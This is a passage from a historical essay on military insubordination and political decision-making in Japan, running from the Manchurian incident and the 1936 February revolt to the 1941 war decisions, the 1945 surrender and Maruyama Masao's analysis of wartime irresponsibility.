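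The independence of supreme command mattered most while the troops were moving, when a consul or a prime minister could only ask officers to stop. Afterwards civilians had more power. The Diet could have changed the law on courts-martial, and the cabinet could have refused to approve Hayashi's spending. But refusal carried a serious risk, because Minami could have resigned and the army might have left his post vacant.

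One of Orbach's explanations, according to Godart's (2019) review of his book in *Japan Review*, is that expansion was a "one-way street". Most of the elite wanted Japan to expand, so a government could hardly punish officers for gaining territory or give the territory back. Orbach adds in a Harvard GSAS profile, *Danny Orbach*, that politicians were too afraid of the army to make concessions to other countries.

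This explanation fits 1931 well, when the Kwantung Army was delivering something that many politicians wanted, but it fits the preceding years less well. After Tanaka fell, Hamaguchi's government returned to a conciliatory policy towards China and signed the London naval treaty despite the navy staff's objections. Yet it did not reopen the Zhang case, although its own party had known the truth while in opposition. Orbach argues in his dissertation that each failure to deal with disobedience made the problem worse. That is plausible here but hard to prove. Itagaki and Ishiwara knew that Kōmoto had escaped a trial, but he had also lost his army career, and they went ahead anyway.

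### Later careers

| Officer | Part in 1928 or 1931 | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Kōmoto | Organized Zhang's murder | Director of the South Manchurian Railway from 1932 |
| Itagaki | Planned the Mukden attack | Army minister, 1938–39 |
| Ishiwara | Planned the Mukden attack | Head of operations at the General Staff, 1937 |
| Honjō | Approved the wider attack | The emperor's chief military aide; baron |
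| Hayashi | Sent troops across the Yalu | Army minister, 1934; prime minister, 1937 |
| Tatekawa | Failed to stop the plot | Ambassador to the Soviet Union, 1940 |
| Minami | Defended the army in cabinet | Commander of the Kwantung Army; governor-general of Korea |
| Ōyama | Signed the false report on the explosion | Head of the army ministry's legal bureau |

Several of these men were able and might have risen anyway. But Kōmoto owed his railway post to the conquest of Manchuria, and Honjō received his title for it. Officers whose unauthorized actions abroad succeeded could still have distinguished careers, despite the penal code. After the war, the Allies' International Military Tribunal for the Far East sentenced Itagaki to death and Minami to life imprisonment for their part in Japan's wars, not for disobeying their own government.

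In 1936 Ishiwara, then at the General Staff, went to Manchuria to stop the Kwantung Army from interfering in Inner Mongolia. According to a much-repeated story, Mutō Akira, a Kwantung Army staff officer, answered that they were only doing what Ishiwara had done in 1931.

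## Who punishes mutiny at home: Tokyo, 1931 to 1936

While the officers who had seized Manchuria rose to high posts, others plotted to overthrow the government in Tokyo. The courts and the army treated most of the plotters mildly until 1936. In February of that year, junior officers occupied the centre of the capital with about 1,500 soldiers, and the army shot the leaders of the revolt.

### The young officers

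The rebels of 1936 came from a loose group known as the young officers, which had about a hundred regular members, mostly lieutenants and captains stationed around Tokyo. They had graduated from the Army Academy but not from the Army War College, whose graduates by custom took the senior staff posts, so they spent their careers with ordinary soldiers, nearly all of whom came from poor families. Victoria (2022), in *Japan's Shōwa Restoration Movement*, puts landless tenants at about 44% of the farming population, and the depression and repeated bad harvests had deepened rural poverty. Prince Chichibu, who served in the same regiment as some of the young officers, complained to his brother, the emperor, in 1931 that families were selling soldiers' sisters as barmaids and geisha.

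The officers blamed party politicians, big business and courtiers for coming between the emperor and his people. They wanted a "Shōwa Restoration", named after the reigning emperor's era and modelled on the Meiji Restoration of 1868. Loyal men would remove the bad advisers, and the emperor would then use his full powers to help the poor. Victoria points out that the movement never agreed on how many people it had to kill or what to do if the emperor refused to carry out the reforms.

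Much of their economic thinking came from Kita Ikki, a civilian who combined socialism at home with conquest abroad. In *General Outline of Measures for the Reorganization of Japan*, Kita (1923) proposed that the emperor suspend the constitution for three years and dissolve both houses of the Diet. The state would run major industries, limit private wealth and redistribute farmland. Workers would get a share of profits but no right to strike. Japan would take Manchuria and then conquer Siberia and Australia.

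Kita denied that the emperor was of divine descent. He wanted to nationalize the emperor's property and use him as a figurehead under military control. The young officers wanted the emperor to rule in person, so they must have ignored this part of the plan or failed to see what it meant.

### The army's factions

Some generals of the Imperial Way faction protected the young officers. The faction, led by Araki Sadao and Mazaki Jinzaburō, valued fighting spirit over equipment and saw the Soviet Union as the main enemy. Its rivals in the Control faction, associated with General Nagata Tetsuzan, wanted mechanized forces and a planned economy that could sustain a long war. As army minister, Araki filled many important posts with his supporters, but after he left in 1934 the Control faction replaced many of them.

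That November the army arrested Captain Muranaka Takaji and Isobe Asaichi, an army paymaster, for plotting a coup with cadets. The two men said that Control faction officers had framed them, according to the National Diet Library's *Army Factional Infighting*. The army suspended them without prosecuting them. In July 1935 Army Minister Hayashi Senjūrō forced Mazaki out as inspector-general of military training. Muranaka and Isobe wrote a pamphlet attacking their enemies and lost their commissions for it. On 12 August Lieutenant Colonel Aizawa Saburō walked into Nagata's office and killed him.

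### What earlier plotters had suffered

Aizawa and his friends had reason to expect leniency. In March 1931 officers and civilians had planned a coup that would have made General Ugaki prime minister. The plan failed, and the plotters suffered little for it. Victoria reports that Marquis Tokugawa Yoshichika, who had given them at least 200,000 yen, never faced charges.

In October the Cherry Society, the secret officers' group that had helped with the Mukden plot, planned to kill Japan's civilian and military leaders with machine guns, naval bombers and poison gas, and then make Araki prime minister (Orbach, 2018, *Pure Spirits*). The military police detained the plot's leaders for ten days at a luxurious inn, with alcohol and geisha. Some of them soon resumed their careers.

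| Crime | Who judged it | Punishment of the main offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting of Prime Minister Hamaguchi, 1930 | Civilian courts | Death for the gunman, commuted to life; free in 1940 |
| October plot, 1931 | Nobody | Ten days' detention |
| Murders of a former finance minister and a business leader, early 1932 | Civilian court | Life for the killers and their leader; free in 1940 |
| Murder of Prime Minister Inukai, May 1932: naval officers | Naval court-martial | Up to 15 years |
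| The same: army accomplices | Army court-martial | Lighter than the navy's sentences |
| The same: civilian accomplices | Civilian court | Life for the two main defendants |

The civilian courts were stricter than the military ones, although imperial amnesties later undid much of what they had decided. The Supreme Court accepted that Hamaguchi's killer was a patriot but upheld his death sentence, reasoning that society would become intolerable if people settled political differences by violence. At the naval trial, the prosecutor, Yamamoto Kōji, made much the same argument. The judges rejected it, and public anger forced Yamamoto out of the navy.

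Orbach calls the attitude behind these sentences "subjectivism", meaning that an offender's sincerity and love of the emperor counted for more than what he had done. He traces it, like the army's disobedience in general, to the *shishi* of the 1860s. It was strongest in courts-martial, where most judges were officers without legal training and the penal code gave them wide discretion in sentencing. In 1923 a military police captain, Amakasu Masahiko, murdered two anarchists, and his men killed their six-year-old companion. Amakasu was sentenced to ten years in prison and served fewer than three.

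Other scholars stress different causes. John Person points to police agencies that did not cooperate, and to the difficulty of suppressing people whose beliefs were an extreme version of the state's own. Victoria hypothesizes that Inoue Nisshō, who led the assassins of early 1932, also had protectors close to the court. Some of his evidence comes from Inoue's own recollections. Such protection would help explain why Prince Konoe later took Inoue into his household as an adviser, but the naval officers' mild sentences can be explained without it, because much of the press and both service ministers were on their side.

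Aizawa's court-martial opened in public in January 1936 and went much the same way as the trials of 1933. He shouted at the judge. His counsel produced a letter that schoolgirls had written in their own blood and a jar containing a supporter's severed finger. The young officers saw how much sympathy he attracted and wanted to act while the trial continued. They also had a deadline, because the army had announced that the 1st Division, to which most of them belonged, would leave for Manchuria in the spring.

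### 26 to 29 February 1936

The rebels drew up a list of seven men:

| Target | Position | Main complaint against him | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saitō Makoto | Lord keeper of the privy seal, a senior adviser at court | London naval treaty; Mazaki's removal | Killed |
| Takahashi Korekiyo | Finance minister | Trying to weaken the military | Killed |
| Watanabe Jōtarō | Inspector-general of military training | Taking Mazaki's post; supporting Minobe's theory of the emperor | Killed |
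| Okada Keisuke | Prime minister | London treaty; Minobe's theory | Escaped |
| Suzuki Kantarō | Grand chamberlain | London treaty | Badly wounded |
| Makino Nobuaki | Former lord keeper | London treaty | Escaped |
| Saionji Kinmochi | Elder statesman | London treaty; his choice of cabinets | Rebels cancelled the attack |

The rebels left their barracks in the snow before four in the morning on 26 February, and most of the attacks began at five. About 280 men stormed Prime Minister Okada's residence, killed four policemen and shot Okada's brother-in-law, Colonel Matsuo, whom they mistook for Okada. A fifth policeman died defending Makino at an inn outside Tokyo. Some 500 men took the police headquarters, and 160 seized the army ministry and the General Staff building. The official count of 1,483 rebels left out 75 soldiers whom a lieutenant had led into the palace grounds.

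At 6.30 the rebels read their demands to Army Minister Kawashima Yoshiyuki. Kawashima went to the palace, where the emperor told him to suppress the revolt. That afternoon Araki, Mazaki and other senior generals instead drafted a proclamation to the rebels in Kawashima's name. It said that the emperor had heard of their purpose, that the generals recognized their sincere motives, and that everything else depended on the emperor's will. A second version recognized their "actions" rather than their motives.

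The National Diet Library's *The 2.26 Incident of 1936* says that the generals meant to get the rebels back to their units and that the changes in wording caused confusion. That may be true of some of the generals, but Kawashima already knew what the emperor wanted and could have said so. The army's next steps encouraged the rebels even more. The Tokyo garrison put them under a regular colonel and told them to keep order in the district they had seized. When martial law began early on 27 February, the martial law commander, Kashii Kōhei, assigned them to enforce it there.

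Other officers were preparing to fight the rebels. Sugiyama Hajime, vice-chief of the General Staff, refused to accept a new cabinet and called in troops from outside the city. The navy, which had three admirals on the rebels' list, brought forty warships into Tokyo Bay. Ishiwara Kanji was furious that the rebels had used troops without authorization, although he had helped start a war without permission in 1931.

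At five in the morning on 28 February the army released an imperial command for the rebels to leave their positions. Their divisional commander, Hori Takeo, told two of the rebels that no such command existed. Later that day the officers offered to kill themselves if the emperor sent a messenger, then changed their minds and decided to resist. By the next morning more than 20,000 troops and 22 tanks had surrounded them. Aircraft dropped leaflets, and the soldiers were told by radio that it was not too late to go back. Most did, and the revolt ended that afternoon without a battle. Two of the rebel officers killed themselves, one that day and the other a week later.

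### Disobedience in the emperor's name

The Rescript of 1882 told soldiers to treat a superior's order as the emperor's own. The rebels reasoned that they no longer owed this obedience to a superior who had gone against the emperor's true wishes. Willamette University's *February 26 Incident (Ni-ni roku jiken)* translates part of their manifesto, which accuses statesmen, bureaucrats, politicians and "military cliques" of having "usurped His Majesty's right of supreme command". The manifesto cites the London naval treaty and Mazaki's dismissal as evidence.

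The Seiyūkai had made the same charge over the treaty in 1930, but against a civilian cabinet. Mazaki's dismissal was an internal army decision, arranged by the army minister. By calling it usurpation too, the rebels used the independence of supreme command to justify disobeying generals. By this reasoning, a captain could decide that any officer between him and the throne was one of the bad advisers.

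This reasoning worked only while the emperor's wishes remained unclear. The rebels had tried to control those wishes by controlling direct access to him, the privilege that army chiefs had used against prime ministers. The lieutenant who entered the palace grounds meant to hold the main gate and admit only people the rebels approved of, but the guard commander discovered his part in the revolt and ordered him out at gunpoint.

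The rebel officers did not allow their own men the same freedom of judgement. They told the non-commissioned officers of the plan only hours beforehand and said nothing to the soldiers, about 70% of whom were less than a month out of basic training. Second Lieutenant Imaizumi Yoshimichi heard of the plan from his superior at about three in the morning, according to Jiji Press' *Memorial Held in Tokyo over Feb. 26 Incident 90 Years Ago* (2026), and later received a four-year prison sentence. Several non-commissioned officers said afterwards that they had been in no position to refuse. The mutiny could hardly have happened if the lower ranks had been as ready to question orders as their officers.

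### What the rebels wanted

*Revolt in Japan* (Shillony 1973) was the first full study of the leaders' backgrounds and ideas. According to Shillony, they wanted to abolish the privileged classes, redistribute wealth and put the economy under state control. Victoria and the German historian Gerhard Krebs agree that their programme was anti-capitalist and favoured the poor. Herbert Bix disagrees, arguing that few of the leaders rebelled because of the farm depression and that they mainly wanted faster rearmament.

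Shillony's version seems closer to what the rebels believed, even if their immediate aims were narrower. They demanded that Kawashima arrest four generals, including Ugaki and Minami, dismiss three staff officers and give Araki command of the Kwantung Army. These demands concern the army's internal quarrels and mention neither tenant farmers nor weapons. But the rebels believed that reform was for the emperor to decide once they had removed his advisers, so leaving out land reform does not show that they were indifferent to it.

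Orbach focuses more on why the officers expected to escape punishment, arguing that they saw themselves as modern *shishi* and thought their pure motives would protect them, as in 1932. Godart (2019) highlights Orbach's further argument that the initiative had moved steadily down the ranks, from the senior men behind the Taiwan expedition to the colonels of 1931 and the lieutenants and captains of 1936. Orbach's explanation fits well with Shillony's account, since the officers' grievances explain their choice of enemies and the sentences given to earlier rebels explain their confidence. Orbach goes too far in saying that they acted without thorough planning. They had no plan for governing, but they chose a night when they and their allies were the duty officers and had access to the ammunition.

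### The trials

An emergency ordinance of 4 March created a special court-martial. It sat behind closed doors, and the accused had no defence counsel, witnesses or right of appeal. In earlier trials, judges had let defendants talk about their motives for days, but now they restricted them to describing what they had done.

The accused argued that the army minister had approved their actions, that the army had made them part of its martial-law force and that nobody had formally delivered the imperial command to them. These arguments were reasonable given what Kawashima, Kashii and Hori had told the rebels, but they were a weak defence for the murders, which came before any general had approved anything.

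In the main trial the court sentenced 17 of the 23 defendants to death. A firing squad shot 15 of them in July 1936. The army kept Muranaka and Isobe alive to testify against Kita and Nishida Mitsugi, a former lieutenant who had led the young officers, and shot all four in August 1937. This brought the number of executions to 19, not counting Aizawa's. Across all the trials for the attacks, the judges were much more lenient with the lower ranks, convicting 43 of 73 non-commissioned officers and only 3 of 19 private soldiers.

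Kita and Nishida had done little more than encourage the rebels by telephone. The presiding judge, Yoshida Isao, objected that the charge of leading the revolt did not fit them, but the generals now in control of the army had decided that both men must die. The court acquitted Mazaki, the most prominent officer to stand trial, although his own testimony largely proved the case against him.

Orbach attributes the new severity to the emperor's open condemnation of the rebels, after which a defence based on loyalty collapsed. This is persuasive for the rebels but less so for Aizawa, who had killed Nagata six months earlier and had disobeyed no imperial command. His case suggests that the army's leaders had also become frightened, now that the young officers had killed two generals and taken over the army's headquarters. Victoria suggests that the emperor wanted to deter a movement that might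 have put Chichibu on the throne, but Yoshida's protest points to the generals as the ones who insisted on Kita's death.

### A quieter capital and a weaker cabinet

The American ambassador, Joseph Grew, predicted that such revolts would recur unless Japan had something like Roosevelt's New Deal. The reforms did not come, yet there was no other military revolt in Tokyo until the night before the surrender in August 1945. The executions must have had much to do with this, since officers could no longer count on a short sentence and a sympathetic press. The army also removed the generals who had protected them, and by the end of April 1936 it had taken nine of its twelve full generals off the active list. Terauchi Hisaichi, who succeeded Kawashima, later said that if every officer who had supported the rebels had resigned, the army would not have had enough senior men to replace them.

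The cabinet gained nothing from this, because the army had judged the rebels in its own court and chosen which generals to retire. The army emerged more united, under leaders who also wanted to direct national policy, and two of the statesmen who might have resisted them were dead. Orbach thinks the revolt convinced civilian leaders that they had to accommodate the army to prevent another. The army's leaders encouraged this fear, and that spring they got Hirota to change his list of ministers and restore the active-duty rule.

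Godart accepts that fear of rebellion limited what Japan's leaders could do, but he thinks Orbach is too quick to explain the wars that followed by that fear. The war with China, for example, also depended on the fighting itself, debates within the General Staff and Chinese decisions. The effect on cabinets is easier to see, since fear of more violence kept the court from helping Ugaki form one in January 1937.

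## Who has the last word: the emperor and his advisers, 1929 to 1945

The revolt of February 1936 collapsed after Emperor Hirohito made it clear that he wanted it suppressed, but he seldom made his wishes so clear. Hirohito, who came to the throne in 1926, commanded the army and navy and appointed every minister, and only he had the authority to settle disputes between them. Yet his ministers and chiefs of staff expected him to approve whatever they had agreed on. If they could not agree, or if one of them acted without the others, the decision fell to him, although his advisers had taught him not to make such decisions.

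Hirohito's advisers had reasons to discourage him from choosing policy himself. The constitution called the emperor "sacred and inviolable" and made his ministers responsible for their advice, so if he chose a policy and it failed, the blame could reach the throne. Saionji, the last of the elder statesmen, also admired the British monarchy and wanted Hirohito to reign in much the same way.

The emperor still had some influence. A minister or chief of staff usually described a proposal to him informally before submitting it. If the emperor asked a pointed question, an experienced official took it as an objection and revised the proposal. The emperor could therefore change a policy without refusing anything, as long as the official was willing to respond this way.

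### The rebuke of Tanaka, 1929

Prime Minister Tanaka Giichi had promised the emperor strict action over the murder of Zhang Zuolin. According to Shingetsu News Agency's *Giichi Tanaka and the Hardline Turn* (2024), he delayed his next report as long as he could, then said that the army had played no part. He was horrified that the emperor, then aged 28, did not believe him. Tanaka resigned on 2 July 1929 and died that September.

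The emperor gave his own account in 1946, in a series of talks with court officials known as the monologue, which Wakabayashi summarizes in *Emperor Hirohito on Localized Aggression in China*. The emperor said he had asked Tanaka whether he was not going back on his word, and why he did not resign. He put this down to youthful rashness, and said he had then resolved to approve every cabinet decision, even those he disagreed with.

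The rebuke was less impulsive than he suggested. Makino Nobuaki, the lord keeper of the privy seal, had discussed it beforehand with other court officials, and Saionji had objected that an emperor should not bring down a cabinet.

Although the rebuke cost Tanaka his office, nobody put Colonel Kōmoto on trial for the murder. The emperor's complaint against Tanaka helps to explain why. According to Honjō Shigeru, later his chief military aide, the emperor said he would have forgiven Tanaka for admitting that politics had forced him to break his promise, but Tanaka had wanted him to approve a false report. The historian Inoue Kiyoshi concludes that the emperor cared less about exposing the truth than about not having to lie himself. That may be a little harsh, since according to Nezu Masashi the emperor had at first wanted to tell foreign countries what had happened. But he then approved the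 army's mild penalties, saying only that soldiers should make no more such mistakes.

### Shanghai and Rehe, 1932 and 1933

In early 1932, as Japanese and Chinese troops fought in Shanghai, the emperor personally told General Shirakawa Yoshinori, who was leaving to take command there, to confine the fighting to that area. As army minister, Shirakawa had resisted a trial for Kōmoto, but this time he did as the emperor asked and halted on 3 March. The chief of the General Staff, Prince Kan'in, criticized him for it. After Shirakawa's death the emperor secretly sent his widow a poem of thanks. But the emperor had publicly praised the troops for displaying Japan's military might, and Wakabayashi points out that this praise had far more influence than a private poem.

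A year later the emperor tried to stop an attack and failed. The Kwantung Army wanted to take Rehe, a Chinese province between Manchuria and the Great Wall. On 4 February 1933 the emperor gave Kan'in his approval, provided the troops did not cross the Wall. Four days later Prime Minister Saitō Makoto told the emperor that the cabinet opposed the attack because of its likely effect on the League of Nations. The emperor sent his chief military aide, General Nara Takeji, to tell Kan'in that he wanted to withdraw his approval.

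On 11 February Saitō returned and said that the cabinet still wanted to stop the attack, but that the army insisted it already had the emperor's sanction. The emperor asked Nara whether he could use his supreme command to cancel the operation. Nara replied that stopping it was the cabinet's job, and that an imperial order might cause a serious upheaval and bring down the government. The emperor gave way and repeated his condition about the Wall.

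The emperor and the prime minister both wanted to stop the attack, so the emperor's resolution to follow the cabinet does not explain this outcome. Saitō thought the emperor's approval prevented him from acting, while Nara expected Saitō to act. Neither Kan'in nor Nara was willing to deliver an order that would have set the throne openly against the army. The emperor had also weakened his position by approving the plan before he knew the cabinet's view, since the army could now present its obedience to his first decision as loyalty.

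The attack began later that month, and in March Japan announced that it was leaving the League. The troops crossed the Wall in April, pulled back after the emperor complained, and crossed it again in May.

### The order of February 1936

In 1936 the emperor left his officials much less room for interpretation. He called the mutineers rebels as soon as Honjō told him about them. Historydraft's *The February 26 Rebellion was suppressed* adds that he wanted a report from Honjō every thirty minutes and, the next day, threatened to lead the Imperial Guard Division against them himself. He also took the advice of Kido Kōichi, then a court secretary, and refused to let the cabinet resign before the revolt was over. A new cabinet would have given the rebels some of what they wanted.

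Several generals at first softened the emperor's message, but the order eventually worked. This was partly because the navy and the vice-chief of the General Staff already wanted to fight the rebels, and partly because the rebels could hardly claim to act for an emperor who had condemned them.

The emperor later said that he had acted autocratically only because he thought the prime minister and other ministers were dead. This is not entirely convincing, because Home Minister Gotō Fumio became acting prime minister on the first day, so the emperor did have a cabinet. He may simply have been angrier than usual, since the rebels had attacked men who worked with him every day.

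The emperor's anger was not always enough to control the army. In July 1938 he told Kan'in and Army Minister Itagaki Seishirō, who had planned the Mukden attack, that the army's behaviour had disgusted him from the start. He complained that men at the front had defied headquarters at Mukden and again at the beginning of the war with China in 1937. But he did not punish anyone, and Itagaki stayed in office.

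### The surrender, August 1945

By August 1945 the emperor's advisers could not agree on how to end the war. On 9 August, three days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria. The six men who directed the war were the prime minister, the foreign minister, the two service ministers and the two chiefs of staff. All six wanted to preserve the throne, and three would have surrendered on that condition alone. The other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit an occupation. The full cabinet could not agree either.

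A deadlocked cabinet normally resigned. Prime Minister Suzuki Kantarō, the former grand chamberlain whom the rebels had shot in 1936, instead called an imperial conference, a formal meeting in the emperor's presence. This required the signatures of both chiefs of staff, which Suzuki's chief secretary had collected in advance. Late that night Suzuki reported the deadlock and asked the emperor to decide. The emperor chose the single condition, and the cabinet adopted his choice as its own.

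The Allies replied that their commander would have authority over the emperor, and the army minister and both chiefs of staff objected. The chiefs would probably not have signed another request, so on 14 August the emperor summoned the ministers and chiefs himself and told them to accept. Every minister signed the rescript announcing the surrender, including Army Minister Anami Korechika, who then killed himself. During the night a group of officers murdered the commander of the Imperial Guard Division and used forged orders to occupy the palace grounds. They searched for the recording of the emperor's surrender speech but did not find it, and the regional commander ended the revolt by morning. The emperor also sent princes abroad to make sure the armies there laid down their weapons.

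| Occasion | What the emperor wanted | Where his advisers stood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka, 1929 | An honest report | Makino favoured a rebuke; Saionji objected | Tanaka resigned, but nobody stood trial |
| Shanghai, 1932 | To limit the fighting | The commander agreed; the chief of the General Staff did not | The fighting stopped |
| Rehe, 1933 | To cancel an attack he had approved | The prime minister agreed; the army did not | The attack went ahead |
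| Tokyo, 1936 | To suppress the revolt | The navy agreed; the generals were divided | The rebels gave up |
| Surrender, 1945 | To accept the Allied terms | Evenly divided | Japan surrendered |

The emperor could remove a prime minister on his own, but to control troops he needed someone able and willing to carry out his order. Shirakawa was willing in 1932, and in 1945 Anami and the army's chief of staff obeyed although they disagreed. In the case of Rehe, the emperor had only a prime minister to act for him, and the prime minister could not command the army.

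Suzuki's method may also have mattered, because asking the emperor to choose between two groups of advisers let him decide without overruling all of them. This does not fully explain why the emperor waited until August. Konoe Fumimaro, a former prime minister, had urged him to end the war in February 1945. According to Wakabayashi, the emperor wanted to defeat the Americans at Taiwan before negotiating. He then hoped for a victory at Okinawa, and after losing it he still thought a victory in Yunnan, in southwestern China, might help. For most of that year, therefore, he and the generals wanted much the same thing.

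### Deciding on war in 1941

Vice Admiral Hirata Noboru, a former imperial military aide, later wondered whether those around the emperor might have had him intervene at the start of the war, as he did at the end. In 1941 the emperor's advisers wrote their differing positions into the same document instead of disagreeing openly before him.

The main body was the liaison conference, where the prime minister, the foreign minister and the service ministers met the two chiefs of staff. The prime minister could not overrule anyone there, so every important decision needed general agreement. Mid-ranking army and navy officers wrote most of the drafts and bargained over the wording beforehand. The Diet had little influence by then, since all the parties had dissolved themselves in 1940, as the National Diet Library notes.

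Major decisions then went to an imperial conference. The emperor usually sat in silence while the president of the Privy Council asked questions for him. Time's *Japan the Plan* describes a typical result from 1938, when the government announced that the conference had "deliberated carefully" on its China policy and adopted it unchanged.

Historians such as Moriyama Atsushi use the term *ryōron heiki*, "writing both arguments side by side", to describe how the drafters avoided a choice. The imperial conference of 2 July 1941 is a clear example. Germany had just invaded the Soviet Union. Foreign Minister Matsuoka Yōsuke and part of the army wanted to join the attack, while others wanted to move south towards the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia. The conference approved an advance into southern Indochina, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. It also approved preparations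 to attack the Soviet Union if Germany did well, and the continuation of the war in China. Japan could not have fought all these wars at once, but each group got part of what it wanted.

Japanese troops entered southern Indochina at the end of July, and the United States cut off Japan's oil. The choice Japan had postponed was now urgent, because the navy would run out of fuel in roughly two years. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, therefore thought that Japan should fight soon if it was going to fight at all. But navy leaders told the emperor that they could not expect a great victory like the one over Russia at Tsushima in 1905, and were not certain to win.

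### The conference of 6 September

The next policy paper had three main points:

1. Japan would complete its preparations for war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands by about the end of October.
2. Meanwhile it would try to obtain its demands by diplomacy.
3. If it saw no prospect of success by early October, it would immediately decide on war.

A diplomat could read this paper as a plan to negotiate, with war as a last resort, but the general staffs saw it as a decision for war with about a month's delay. When Konoe, who was prime minister again, showed it to the emperor on 5 September, the emperor remarked that it put war preparations first and diplomacy second. Konoe answered that the order did not reflect their importance.

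The emperor then questioned the chiefs of staff. By Konoe's account, the army's chief, Sugiyama Hajime, thought he could finish the operations in the South Pacific in about three months. The emperor reminded him that as army minister in 1937 he had promised to settle the fighting in China in about a month. Sugiyama said that China was very large. The emperor asked whether the Pacific was not even larger, and Sugiyama had no answer.

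At the conference the next day, the president of the Privy Council, Hara Yoshimichi, asked whether diplomacy came first. The navy minister said that it did, but the chiefs of staff stayed silent. The emperor broke with custom and read out a poem in which his grandfather, the Meiji emperor, asked why the winds and waves rage if all the people of the world are brothers. The chiefs hurriedly agreed that diplomacy came first. But nobody changed the paper, so the early October deadline remained.

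The emperor usually objected by hinting, as he did with the poem, and this had little effect. An official who shared his doubts could have used the poem to reopen the discussion, but the chiefs only had to say they agreed with it and leave their text unchanged.

### The navy passes the decision on

By October the negotiations had stalled over the American demand that Japan withdraw its troops from China, which Army Minister Tōjō Hideki refused. Navy leaders doubted that Japan could win a long war with the United States, but they did not want to say so officially. For years the navy had justified its claims on money and steel by preparing for such a war, and admitting its doubts could mean losing them to the army.

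On 12 October Konoe met his senior ministers at his house. Navy Minister Oikawa Koshirō said Japan had to choose between war and diplomacy, and left the choice to the prime minister. Konoe said he preferred diplomacy because he had no confidence in a war. Tōjō answered that Konoe should have raised this before the September conference, and that a prime minister could not decide alone because the general staffs also had to agree.

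Oikawa had in effect given Konoe permission to avoid war, but he had not said openly that the navy could not fight. That statement might have changed the army's position, as Tōjō let it be known that he would have to think again if the navy made it. Konoe could also have asked Oikawa for a plain answer in front of Tōjō, but he resigned on 16 October instead.

Kido, now lord keeper of the privy seal and the emperor's closest adviser, recommended Tōjō as the next prime minister because he thought Tōjō could control the army. He told Tōjō, on the emperor's behalf, to reconsider the whole policy without being bound by the decision of 6 September. This was a considerable intervention, because an imperial conference had approved that decision only six weeks earlier, but the emperor did not tell Tōjō what to decide.

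Tōjō did reconsider. On 1 November a liaison conference lasting about 17 hours compared avoiding war, starting one at once, and continuing to negotiate while preparing to attack. It chose the third option, with midnight on 30 November as the deadline for negotiations. The new navy minister, Shimada Shigetarō, had accepted the possibility of war and was asking for more steel. The same officials and staffs in effect repeated the September decision with a later deadline.

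The emperor had one more chance to intervene. On 30 November his brother Prince Takamatsu, a naval officer, told him that the navy would still prefer to avoid war. The emperor summoned Shimada and Nagano, who assured him that they were confident. He then had Kido tell Tōjō to go ahead, and an imperial conference approved the war the next day.

### Maruyama's system of irresponsibility

Maruyama Masao, a political scientist who had served in the army as a private, tried to explain how a country could start such a war without anyone seeming to decide on it. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, he made his name with an essay published in the journal *Sekai* in May 1946. In it he wrote that Nazi leaders must have known they had chosen war, whereas he could find nobody in Japan who was conscious of having started one.

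He thought the cause lay in how officials and soldiers understood their own authority. A man's importance depended on how close he stood to the emperor, the source of all value, so each man tended to treat his own interests as the emperor's and his opponents as enemies of the throne. This was also why officers so fiercely defended the independence of supreme command, which was their claim to a direct connection with the emperor. This view of authority encouraged each part of the army and government to guard its own territory and to expand at the expense of others.

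Maruyama called a second feature the transfer of oppression. Each person submitted to those above him and made up for it by bullying those below. He took the idea from the nineteenth-century writer Fukuzawa Yukichi, who compared it to lending money to the neighbour on the west and demanding repayment from the neighbour on the east. Private soldiers had nobody below them at home, and Maruyama thought this helped explain why they treated people in China and the Philippines so brutally.

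Stevens, in *Arendt and Maruyama*, argues that even the emperor, at the top of the hierarchy, could not decide freely, because his authority came from his ancestors. Officers and ministers used his name to justify decisions he had not made.

In a second essay, published in 1949, Maruyama used the records of the Tokyo trial to describe how this worked among Japan's wartime leaders. He noticed that defendants often claimed they had privately opposed a policy but accepted it once it was under way. General Koiso Kuniaki said that he had disagreed with several major steps towards war. When the prosecutor asked why he had then taken high office, he explained that the Japanese custom was to work for a national policy once the government had adopted it.

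Other defendants cited the limits of their jobs in their defense. Mutō Akira, who had helped bring down Yonai's cabinet, told the court that his Military Affairs Bureau handled political business but did not engage in politics.

Maruyama sorted the people in this system into three types:

| Type | What he contributed | How he avoided responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Portable shrine | Authority, as a figure whom others carried | He left practical decisions to his subordinates |
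| Official | The power of his office | He claimed to be applying decisions made elsewhere |
| Outlaw | Violence and pressure from below | He held no office that would make him answer for the results |

The first type, the portable shrine, is named after the shrines that people carry through the streets at Japanese festivals, which go wherever the bearers take them. The emperor was the highest portable shrine, but a general could be one to his own staff. The same person could belong to more than one type. Stevens explains that the outlaws created faits accomplis, which the leaders then had to turn into policy. This describes the Mukden attack fairly well, except that Itagaki and Ishiwara were staff officers with official posts rather than thugs on the margins.

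The typology fits the events of October 1941 better. Oikawa, Konoe and Tōjō each held real power, and each described the decision as belonging partly to someone else. But the main pressure on them came from colleagues of similar rank. Dore makes a related criticism in *Maruyama and Japanese Thought*, where he suspects that individuals lost their sense of responsibility among their peers at least as much as by acting for a superior. Oikawa's behaviour supports this, since as navy minister he was mainly protecting the navy's standing against the army.

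### Did the defendants mean what they said?

The men whose testimony Maruyama used in 1949 had faced possible death sentences. The prosecution accused them of conspiring to wage aggressive war, so the obvious defence was to deny that they had much influence. Many also wanted to protect the emperor, and that was easier if they described a government in which he could not refuse his advisers.

On 31 December 1947, Tōjō testified at his trial that no Japanese subject would act against the emperor's will, which implied that the emperor had wanted the war. The chief prosecutor, who had instructions to keep the emperor out of the case, arranged through intermediaries for Tōjō to correct himself. A week later, Tōjō testified that the emperor had consented reluctantly, on the advice of the government and the high command.

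Maruyama had considered a similar objection in 1946, about prison-camp guards rather than national leaders. The guards insisted that they had tried to improve conditions for prisoners, even though they had also beaten them. Maruyama believed that they saw no contradiction between kindness and violence, and were not merely trying to save themselves. He may be right about the guards, but former ministers with lawyers had more opportunity to prepare a convenient story.

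Maruyama's comparison with Germany also has a weakness. He contrasted the frightened Japanese defendants with Hermann Göring, who laughed in court, but other German leaders at Nuremberg also claimed that they had only followed orders or had known very little. The historian Tsutsui Kiyotada argues more broadly that most of what Maruyama considered distinctive of Japanese fascism also existed in other totalitarian systems, including communist ones.

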